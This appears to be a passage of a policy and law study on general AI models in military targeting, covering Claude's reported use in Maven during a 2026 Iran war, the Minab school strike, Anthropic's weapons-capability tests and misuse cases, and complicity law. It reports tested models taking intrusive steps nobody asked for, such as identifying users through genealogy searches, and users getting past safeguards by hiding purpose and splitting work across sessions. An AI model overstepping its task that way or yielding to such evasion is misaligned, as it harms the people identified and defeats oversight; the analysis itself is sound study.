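On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. US forces identified priority targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. Anthropic's general model, Claude, ran inside Maven and helped select targets. This was already happening, whereas the Ukrainian volunteers did jobs that a general model might one day take over. Much about the target selection is still secret, and published accounts disagree about how much of it Claude did.

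### What Maven and Claude did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google did the early work but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the current system's core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the system also identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes a direction of approach.

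Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Since then, Klare writes, commanders have been able to ask the system for lists of one kind of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Reece (2026) quotes the most specific account of the period before the war, from the Washington Post. While planning for a possible attack was under way, two of the newspaper's sources said, Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates for them and ranked them. Defense One doubts that Claude itself recommended targets. It describes the model as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them simpler to operate. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly reports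 that Claude scans and summarises documents. But the Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among its uses, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

These accounts may be closer than they look, because summarising the files on several hundred sites and putting them in order is a good part of selecting targets. Claude was not the only general model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government also used Elon Musk's AI to support strikes on Iran, which it disclosed in a lawsuit over one of Musk's data centres.

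US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House said these included 1,500 air-defence targets, 1,450 industrial targets and over 2,000 command-and-control sites. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

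Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* includes a statement in which Cooper said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense One notes that department policy also requires humans to select every target.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Sources differ on the death toll. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Defense One reports 175 dead.

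The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The mistake was not hard to discover, since the school had its own website and Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

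It is unclear whether AI contributed. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target list. They think the base was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. O'Connor writes that other press reports blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). More than one of these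 accounts could be true, since software that draws on an old database will copy its errors into a new list.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" in a June interview with Bloomberg and said that Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He still thought the use had not broken the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know whether the military had followed that principle without knowing what Claude did. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's account of its own procedures, which is weaker support than his wording suggests.

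The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished its report months earlier but would hold it back until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News's *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

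### Why a person's final decision does not make earlier work indirect

Amodei's principle concerns who decides on a strike. The causation test concerns who contributes to it, and the answers can differ.

If only the one-step rule applied, nearly everything Maven does would count as indirect participation, because a person makes the final decision. But the integral-part rule also applies, and in Melzer's example of a drone strike, it covers even the crews who only collect data, although a commander oversees the operation.

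The same reasoning applies to a model's output. Suppose an officer planning tonight's raid asks a model which of forty radar sites her aircraft should hit first. The ranking is part of the raid even if she studies it for an hour and rejects half of it. Her review makes mistakes less likely and keeps a person responsible for the result, but it doesn't turn the ranking into general support.

Calling Claude an interface does little to settle whether its work counts as direct participation. Melzer counts the radio operators who pass on orders during the drone strike as direct participants, although they choose nothing. A model does a similar job when it collects the results from Maven's other parts and presents them to an officer planning an attack, but not when it summarises a manual for the same officer.

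Defense One sets out the process that Maven speeds up, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and lists of places such as schools that nobody may strike.
3. A specialist matches the targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
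6. Operations staff write the orders for each unit.

Matching weapons to targets and writing the orders for a planned strike are clearly part of that strike. The lawyer's advice is also part of it, but a model that refused to point out a legal problem would protect nobody. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has also used AI to evaluate the legality of strikes. A better reason for concern about that use is that a commander may substitute the AI's answer for her own judgement. The database is harder to classify, because staff may add most of its targets long before anyone plans to attack them.

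### The case that target lists are indirect

An analyst who recorded the Minab compound as a naval base in 2012 was not working on any particular operation. The United States might never have gone to war with Iran, or might have done so without attacking that base. Her entry resembles Melzer's example of transporting bombs from a factory to storage, and Mačák would not count it as direct participation even if it gave exact coordinates.

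One could also argue that the analyst's entry fails the nexus test, because if there is no armed conflict when she makes it, there are no parties for her to support. This creates a gap for a developer, because planning the opening strike of a war would also fail the test if it were applied literally the night before. The adapted test would have to cover attacks that begin an armed conflict.

The legal argument for treating a standing database as indirect participation seems right, but it doesn't extend to the lists that the Washington Post described, which Maven produced while commanders were planning an attack. The attack was only a possibility then, but so is any operation before someone orders it, and Melzer's bomb-loading example shows that the plan need not be settled for preparation to count as direct participation. Once the war had begun, a new list based on the previous day's damage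 reports would count as part of the next strikes.

| Task | For a standing database | For a strike in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites of a given kind | Indirect | Direct |
| Fixing their coordinates | Indirect | Direct |
| Ranking them | Indirect if by general importance | Direct |
| Choosing weapons | Indirect if only a general study | Direct |
| Checking that a site is still military | Indirect | Direct, but refusal is dangerous |
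| Assessing damage | Indirect if only for the record | Direct if it guides another attack |

The table gives the results of the narrow test. A developer using the wider rule from the Ukrainian cases, which covers any current enemy position, would also decline much of the work in the middle column. A naval base is fixed, so its coordinates remain useful for as long as it stands.

On Albergotti's account, the Minab school stayed on the list for around a decade after the wall went up. Each later reviewer could assume that someone else had checked the entry. This also weakens one practical reason for treating database work more leniently, which is that people may have years to correct a mistake before an attack. A developer worried mainly about error should therefore be concerned about database work even when no strike is planned, though it would probably do better to require regular checks of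 the database than to have its model refuse to work on it.

These cases would at least be easier for a model to distinguish inside Maven than in an ordinary conversation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that users can go from identifying a target to "actioning" it in a single system. Such a system could give the model data on whether planners had already assigned an aircraft or a time to a site. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would let a developer set rules based on that information.

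### Red lines and decision support

A rule that forbids only fully autonomous weapons allows all the work in the table, as long as a person approves each strike. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, criticised such rules in *Testing the Limits*, published by Opinio Juris in August 2026. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon because it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Shoker and Dorsey argue that red lines of this kind require very little and draw attention to extreme cases and away from decision support, the tools that companies already supply to help armies select, rank and validate targets.

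Their main concern is that speed leaves people too little time to judge. They write that the US credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that US forces carried out more strikes in the first 100 hours there than in the first six months against the Islamic State. In Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial if people rubber-stamp what the software recommends.

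The figures for Iran show the pace of the campaign better than the quality of the review. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets, and at a thousand strikes a day, twenty reviewers would have far less time for each target than two thousand would. Many of the sites hit on the first day had also probably been on US lists for years, so the military took much longer to choose them than to strike them. But Minab suggests that a long review can fail too, and a faster one is unlikely to be better unless something else has improved.

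AI's speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites the head of US Air Force special operations as saying that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning to a crew on its way to bomb a target is part of the raid, so a model following the adapted test would have to withhold it. A developer that already allowed its model to help shoot down incoming missiles would have little reason to make it withhold such a warning.

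Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove, before they deploy a system, that soldiers can use it lawfully under realistic pressure. They do not propose that models refuse targeting work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Refusals under the adapted test would have some of the moratorium's effect, but only for one company's models, and they would continue after safeguards existed unless the developer changed its rule.

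### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of these systems reply that better intelligence makes attacks more precise, so fewer civilians die. The idea is older than the current models. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) criticized the debate for focusing on how to keep AI from being indiscriminate and neglecting how armies might use it to protect people. By November 2026, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026).

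The error at Minab gives the argument some support. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make it, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than an analyst can. Military reviewers could have asked for such a comparison if they had noticed something odd, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had. The capability may therefore have existed without saving anyone, which would be a problem with procedures more than with software.

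*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the US military's early use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced the technology, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because the military may also have changed where, how often and whom it attacked. But the findings do count against the claim that AI has been shown to reduce civilian deaths.

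For Iran, Shoker and Dorsey cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days, or a little over 40 a day. They also compare the campaign's tempo with that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which a reported average of 300 civilians died each day. The difference in daily deaths is poor evidence for either defenders or critics of AI, because Iraq was a ground invasion, counts made during a war are often incomplete, and the Iranian total presumably includes people killed by Israel. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing the results of similar strikes with and without it.

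Khlaaf argues that the tools are too unreliable for targeting and puts their baseline accuracy at 30 to 60 percent. A single range for such different systems is hard to interpret, and language models have improved quickly. Her example from Gaza is more useful to a developer. An Israeli system mistranslated an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", and the error put people on a target list before someone caught it. The translation was targeting support in this case, and the error could have killed someone, even though translation looks like one of the safer tasks to give a model.

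### Tools that map civilians near a target

The Pentagon has also developed AI tools for protecting civilians. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a layer for Maven that shows commanders the civilian environment, according to the center's annual report for the year to September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). The center also built a prototype assistant, on the Army's AskSage platform, that helps staff analyse the same kind of data. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent. A defence official told The Intercept (2026) that the Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

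Suppose the staff planning the attack on the Minab base had asked a general model to mark every home, clinic and school within 500 metres. The map would be as much a part of the strike as the estimate of civilian deaths in the depot example, and its belligerent nexus would be just as doubtful. A developer that judged requests only by their closeness to the attack would have its model decline, and the planners would have only the Defense Intelligence Agency's old entry to rely on.

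The closeness criterion would then produce almost the opposite of what anyone wants. The model could help compile a standing list of naval bases, which is where the error at Minab seems to have begun, but could not help with the check that might have revealed the error. Some children might have died because of such a refusal. This objection to the adapted test is stronger than any dispute over what counts as a specific operation. A developer that uses the test needs a written exception that lets the model help identify civilians and protected buildings.

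The exception would need limits. Wrongly reporting a school costs the army some time while an analyst looks again, but wrongly reporting that there is no school may remove the last doubt about a strike. A developer could therefore allow its model to point out signs of civilians but not to certify that a site is clear, and have it list what it could not check. The exception shouldn't cover recommending where a bomb should land, even when the stated aim is to reduce casualties, since that would allow most weapon planning. Some staff would still read a short list of warnings as approval. An army that wanted to attack a hospital could use the same map to find it, so the ordinary rules against helping with war crimes would still have to apply.

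Shoker and Dorsey are sceptical of the 97 percent figure because nobody has independently verified it, an exercise may not resemble a war, and it measures time saved rather than accuracy. They also point out that the center's staff fell from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, which leaves fewer specialists to notice when the assistant is wrong. The same staff hours could now produce about 33 times as many assessments. Civilians benefit if commanders use that capacity to look at each site more closely, but it could also allow more strikes.

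Even so, these doubts are reasons to test the tools, but they don't show that models should refuse to provide them. Shoker and Dorsey themselves argue that when technology makes further precautions feasible, an army may be legally expected to take them. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian harm and co-wrote the 2022 report, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after an operation. A developer deciding whether to keep the exception would learn more from the number of strikes that commanders cancelled or changed after an assessment than from the number of minutes saved.

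## Weapon software: Anthropic's 2026 tests and misuse cases

US planners in the Iran war used Claude to help choose targets. A general model can also help build new weapons by writing the software that steers a rocket or keeps a drone on course. Melzer classes weapons research, design and production as capacity-building, so the adapted test would usually allow this work. Anthropic forbids and tries to block it. On 10 September 2026, the company published tests of how well models do this work, along with an account of people who had used Claude for it.

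### Finding people from their posts and photos

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the open-weight models, it covers Kimi K3 in the most detail.

For one test, a model invented the social media posts of people in two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. The tested models then had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who might interest an intelligence agency. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts, except in the hardest tasks, where people had better hidden the links between their accounts. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview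 finished its full assessment in about 11 minutes. The invented posts were repetitive and not very natural, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how they would perform on real people's posts.

The photo test used 6,000 pictures from Flickr, and the models had no search tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. In an earlier study, the best human players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street scene is, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around each scene.

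An error of 37 km is too large for aiming artillery, but Mythos Preview placed nearly a quarter of the photos within one kilometre, which might be close enough for a drone crew to search. The intelligence officer with a photo of a launcher beside a church could therefore get a useful location, though she might not know whether it was accurate. Anthropic says its tests do not closely imitate finding a target in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

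In another test, models had to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The lowest median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one model placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, usually because they had mentioned a street, a venue or a student residence. The models also regularly tried to identify the users, although they had only been asked to locate them. Two models took a surname from a post about someone's dead grandmother and searched genealogical records for it. A developer can't judge this kind of task from the request alone, because the model may take intrusive steps that nobody asked for.

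### Guidance software for simulated drones

In the weapons tests, each model wrote flight software for a small simulated drone, then used the results of a fixed number of launches to revise the code. The table compares the results for steering a drone into a car with those for finding people.

| Model | Median error, photos | Median error, homes | Hits, parked high-visibility car | Hits, moving car | Hits, all nine settings |
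|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5 was the only model to hit the car when it was painted a drab color, and it did so on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

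Dropping weights on a target was easier. A flight counted as a success if its median miss was under five metres, about the lethal radius of a grenade. Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights against a stationary target and 53% against a slowly moving one. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model on more than 7%. The models also had to navigate with unreliable GPS. Opus 5 got within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights when the signal dropped out, but no model succeeded in the hardest setting, a long route with false signals.

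Opus 5 was well behind the Mythos models at locating photos but ahead of them at steering drones into cars. A developer that used only one kind of test could therefore put its strictest safeguards on the wrong model.

The tests all ran in simulation, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing real hardware. It regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without the internet or help from a human engineer. That is plausible, but the simulated scenery was also much simpler than a real landscape. The tests also didn't directly measure how much a model helps its users, which would require comparing teams that have a model with similar teams that don't. A skilled team might save only time.

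### Weapons work that Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The company picked its most notable cases, so the number is weak evidence of how common such work is.

The Yemeni group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context points to the Houthis.

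The other cases were as follows:

- Freelancers in Russia built software for a swarm of explosive drones. Their design allowed a model on board to pick targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.
- A user in China drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer.
- Another user in China built software for suppressing air defences. It ranked radars and missile batteries by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them.
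- A procurement manager in Moscow looked for intermediaries who could supply European goods despite trade controls.
- An intelligence writer in China compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

Anthropic says it found the weapons developers through its own investigations. In the air-defence case, account data and content flagged by its safeguards pointed to Chinese military research institutes. Governments and UN panels have usually had to piece together information about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas an AI provider can see the work while engineers are still designing the weapon.

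In the Yemeni case, Anthropic banned the accounts only after the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but missed others, because the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. The company has since introduced classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

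### Why the adapted test would allow this work

The adapted test would probably have stopped none of the six. The Moscow manager was arranging supplies, and the briefings on microwave weapons were strategic intelligence. The Russian freelancers designed their swarm with the war in Ukraine in mind, but they were not preparing a particular attack. The ICRC's experts disagreed about armed groups that build missiles, as they did about bomb-makers. But even Schmitt's wider test requires that an attack be almost certain to follow soon, and an attack is not that likely when the rocket has failed its test flight.

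The air-defence software comes closest to direct participation. Partway through the project, its user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot batteries. If officers had been planning that campaign during a war, each ranking would have been part of the campaign. But there was no war, and the user wanted a program that could produce rankings rather than a ranking for a planned attack.

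This shows a weakness in judging requests by how close they are to an attack. Once the program works, an army can run it on its own computers on the night of the attack without sending a general model any request it could refuse. The army got the model's help with target selection months earlier, when the adapted test still treated that help as capacity-building.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* avoids the problem by banning weapons work at any stage. It forbids designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons, arming drones, and developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". An earlier version, which the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, covered weapon design and delivery but did not explicitly mention targeting software. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes that took effect on 12 November as clarifications,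 and says the changes are partly based on misuse over the past year. Anthropic can still agree different terms with some governments.

An engineer who uses Claude to design a missile in peacetime breaks this policy, as does an officer who uses it for fire control in battle, but a clerk who uses it to calculate soldiers' pay does not. The policy is closer to Walzer's distinction between what soldiers need to fight and what they need to live than to Melzer's distinction between direct and indirect participation.

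### Reasons to be stricter than the law

A developer has good reasons to refuse weapon design even though the law treats it as indirect participation in hostilities. One is that a single program can serve many attacks. Working guidance software can be copied onto every drone of the same type at almost no extra cost, and the user keeps it even if the developer later bans them. The location of a mobile launcher, by comparison, helps with one strike and may soon be out of date. A munitions factory also supplies thousands of attacks, but the law protects its workers in order to spare their lives, and that reason does not apply to a model.

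Anthropic's argument is mainly about scarce skills. Few people can write guidance software or trace a person through scattered posts, and their labour is expensive, which has limited who can get either done. Some of the ICRC's experts saw scarcity as relevant too. They generally agreed that weapons scientists keep their protection from direct attack, but some doubted this for a person of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value", such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War. A model is more like a supply of competent engineers, available to anyone with an account, than like one irreplaceable scientist.

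The misuse cases support this argument only in part. According to Anthropic, the people in the four weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware they were using. Claude may have saved them a great deal of work, but only work they could eventually have done themselves. Materials and manufacturing still limit what a small group can build. A refusal would matter most to a group that has the hardware but no programmers, and the Yemeni group is the nearest example.

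The developer also rarely knows who is asking. The torpedo researcher posed as an American defence manufacturer, and the Moscow manager said that a customer wanted German magnetometers for biomedical work. Of nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the drone swarm, eight were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. Under a ban on all weapon design, the model does not have to work out which side a user is on, but a Ukrainian engineer trying to improve a drone that intercepts Shaheds gets the same refusal as the Russian freelancers.

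### Ordinary engineering and imperfect classifiers

Much weapon software closely resembles civilian software. A delivery drone has to navigate when GPS fails, a film crew's drone has to follow a moving car, and a rescue drone may have to drop a life jacket near a swimmer. The Yemeni group started from an open-source autopilot. If its members had asked only why their flight computer misjudged its position in high winds, the correct answer would have been the same as for a hobbyist.

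Some tasks resemble civilian work more closely than others. Navigation without GPS has many peaceful uses, but crashing a drone into a moving vehicle has few. A developer could let its model help freely with navigation but require a convincing explanation before it helps with the crash. This policy would still miss a group that asked for each component separately, as the Yemeni group did. In one cyber case in Anthropic's report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the user had split the work into smaller pieces. Reviewing an account's whole history is likely to catch more than judging each request alone, though it may come too late.

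Classifiers work best on a narrow subject. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built one for conversations about nuclear weapons. In tests it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Drone software is a much broader subject, and Anthropic expects its new weapons classifiers to be imperfect. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary robotics requests would block a thousand of every million, perhaps to stop a handful of weapons projects.

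Anthropic warns approved security researchers that its cyber classifiers may block permitted work. Its policy mentions programmes that let users in cyber security and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards. Drone engineers would benefit from a similar programme, but checking them would be harder than checking who owns a computer network, because a legitimate drone company may also sell to an army.

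### Open-weight models

A user whom Claude refuses can turn to a model without the same safeguards. The Chinese developer of the air-defence software was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude. In one of the biological cases, a platform for researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Nobody can ban a user from a model they have downloaded, and the user can often remove its refusal training.

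Anthropic warns against treating the open-weight models' lag as a form of safety. The company competes with their makers and argues in the same post for preserving democracies' lead in computing power, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But in its figures, the lag varies greatly by task, and so does the value of a refusal. Opus 5 hit the moving car almost thirty times as often as Kimi K3, so refusing that task still withholds help that a user would struggle to get from an open-weight model. Refusing to find someone's home from a week of posts withholds very little, since the median errors were about 20 and 26 km.

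## The Zyklon B suppliers: judging help by what the helper knows

Anthropic's ban on weapons work covers help given long before any attack, but whether it applies still depends on the kind of work the user wants. Criminal law can punish almost any kind of help, even selling pesticide, if the helper knows that it contributes to a crime. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a pest-control firm for supplying the gas that the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz.

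### The trial of Tesch, Weinbacher and Drosihn

*The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, describes an ordinary business. Bruno Tesch owned Tesch & Stabenow, which sold gas for killing lice and other vermin, sent out technicians and taught customers how to use the gas. Its main product was Zyklon B, 99 percent prussic acid. The firm was the sole agent for Zyklon B east of the Elbe, but the manufacturer shipped it directly to customers. According to the prosecution, nearly two tons a month were going to Auschwitz by early 1944.

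The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, told its members they had to be sure that Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew it was to be used to kill people.

Several former employees gave evidence about what Tesch knew, though he denied all their accounts. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said that in 1942 he had seen a travel report in which Tesch suggested killing Jews with gas in an enclosed space, as one kills vermin, and offered to train SS men to do it. A stenographer remembered a report saying that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Another said Tesch had told her that the gas was killing human beings, and had seemed as shocked as she was.

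Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, ran the firm while Tesch travelled, sometimes for 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits. No witness or document showed directly that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people. The prosecution asked the court to infer this from his position and the size of the deliveries. His lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the amount used for even a million murders would not have stood out.

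Joachim Drosihn, the senior technician, inspected delousing chambers at two concentration camps and testified that he had told Tesch of seeing things there that were contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in sales. The judge advocate asked whether Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz, and said that if he could not, no amount of knowledge would make him guilty.

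The court acquitted Drosihn and sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and both were hanged.

Tesch's lawyer made two arguments that an AI company could also make. He said that supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime and, when asking for a lighter sentence, that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. The second argument resembles the point that a user refused by one model can turn to an open-weight model. It may be a good reason to doubt that a refusal will prevent much harm, but the court still sentenced Tesch to death.

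### Why the direct participation tests miss the suppliers

Taking orders for gas would not count as direct participation in hostilities. The gas harmed nobody until a guard released it, and regular bulk deliveries look more like capacity-building than part of a specific operation. Training SS men to kill with it would be much closer to the harm. But murdering prisoners, like torturing them, is not part of the fighting, so even the training would probably lack the belligerent nexus that direct participation requires.

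Direct participation in hostilities is not itself a crime, and someone accused of a crime cannot defend themselves by showing that they did not participate directly. A model that followed only the adapted test would have processed the orders for Auschwitz, even if it had read Sehm's travel report.

### What makes help criminal

Complicity, which international courts usually call aiding and abetting, has the following elements. The second and third come from the judgments in *Specific direction*, a digest by the IRMCT, which took over the Yugoslavia tribunal's work.

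1. Somebody else commits a crime.
2. The helper gives practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on that crime.
3. The helper knows that this assists the crime, and is aware of the crime's essential elements.

The help can come from far away. According to a judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network, prosecutors need not prove that the crime would have failed without the help, or that the helper and the perpetrator had any agreement. The perpetrator may not know about the help. The type of work doesn't matter much either. The appeals judges in the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, noted that accountants, architects and dentists can substantially affect crimes by doing their jobs.

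The knowledge requirement excludes most people whose ordinary work supports a war. A power-station worker usually does not know that a particular camp is killing its prisoners, or that her electricity makes much difference to the killing.

### The dispute over specific direction

For about a year, the Yugoslavia tribunal also required that remote help be "specifically directed" towards the crime. It applied this requirement in the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, who had arranged soldiers and supplies for the Bosnian Serb army. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison, partly for aiding that army's crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. In February 2013 the appeals judges overturned those convictions. According to ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013), they thought that general help with both lawful and unlawful uses is usually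 not enough by itself to meet the requirement. They considered the Bosnian Serb army "an army fighting a war" rather than a purely criminal organisation, and thought Perišić might have known of its crimes while aiming only to support its war effort.

Other judges soon disagreed. In September 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld Taylor's 50-year sentence for helping rebels who murdered, raped and enslaved civilians. International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Charles Ghankay Taylor* quotes the court's view that the test is whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime, "not the particular manner" in which it was given. In the *Šainović* case in January 2014, the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals judges rejected the Perišić ruling, with one dissent, and they rejected it again in 2015.

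Some lawyers found the reasoning thin. On Opinio Juris, *The SCSL’s Incoherent — and Selective — Analysis of Custom* (2013) criticises the Taylor judges' treatment of customary law, and *Specific Direction Again* (2015) complains that the 2015 judgment analysed the question in a single paragraph. The second complaint is fair, but the *Šainović* judges had already examined the post-war trials, national laws and international texts.

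Both sides relied on the post-war trials. The Perišić judges thought the Zyklon B convictions fitted their rule, because the court had heard evidence that the defendants arranged for SS men to learn how to kill with the gas. That explains Tesch's conviction but poorly explains Weinbacher's, since nobody produced direct evidence that he even knew of the killings. The judge advocate also asked the court only whether the men knew of the killings, not whether they had aimed their supplies at murder. The trial therefore seems to support *Šainović*.

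Under the Perišić rule, the developer of a general AI model could know about an army's crimes and still face little legal risk, because such a model is almost by definition general help. But the rule did respond to a real problem. Many armies at war commit some crimes, and their suppliers learn of them from the news, so a test based on knowledge alone could make many suppliers liable. The later judgments address this only by requiring that the help have a substantial effect on the crimes themselves.

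### Purpose, and help between states

The International Criminal Court has a narrower rule. Article 25(3)(c) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. Lawyers disagree about how much this requires beyond knowledge. On a strict reading, Tesch might have escaped conviction if he sold the gas only to make money. But Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and under that provision, knowing that the group intends the crime can be enough. The court tries only individuals, so it could try an AI company's managers but not the company itself.

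Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state break international law if it knows the circumstances and would itself be breaking the law by committing the same act. The Commission's commentary adds that the helping state must intend to facilitate the unlawful act, so the argument about purpose comes up here too. Article 16 could apply to a government that passes on targeting data, but not to a private developer acting on its own account.

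### Four requests judged by closeness and by knowledge

A developer could base a rule for models on complicity. The model would decline if it knew, from the request and anything else it had seen, that its output would substantially help someone commit a serious crime. The table compares this rule with the adapted test, which judges requests mainly by how close they are to an attack. The last column adds the Perišić requirement.

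| Request | Adapted test | Knowledge | Knowledge and specific direction |
|---|---|---|---|
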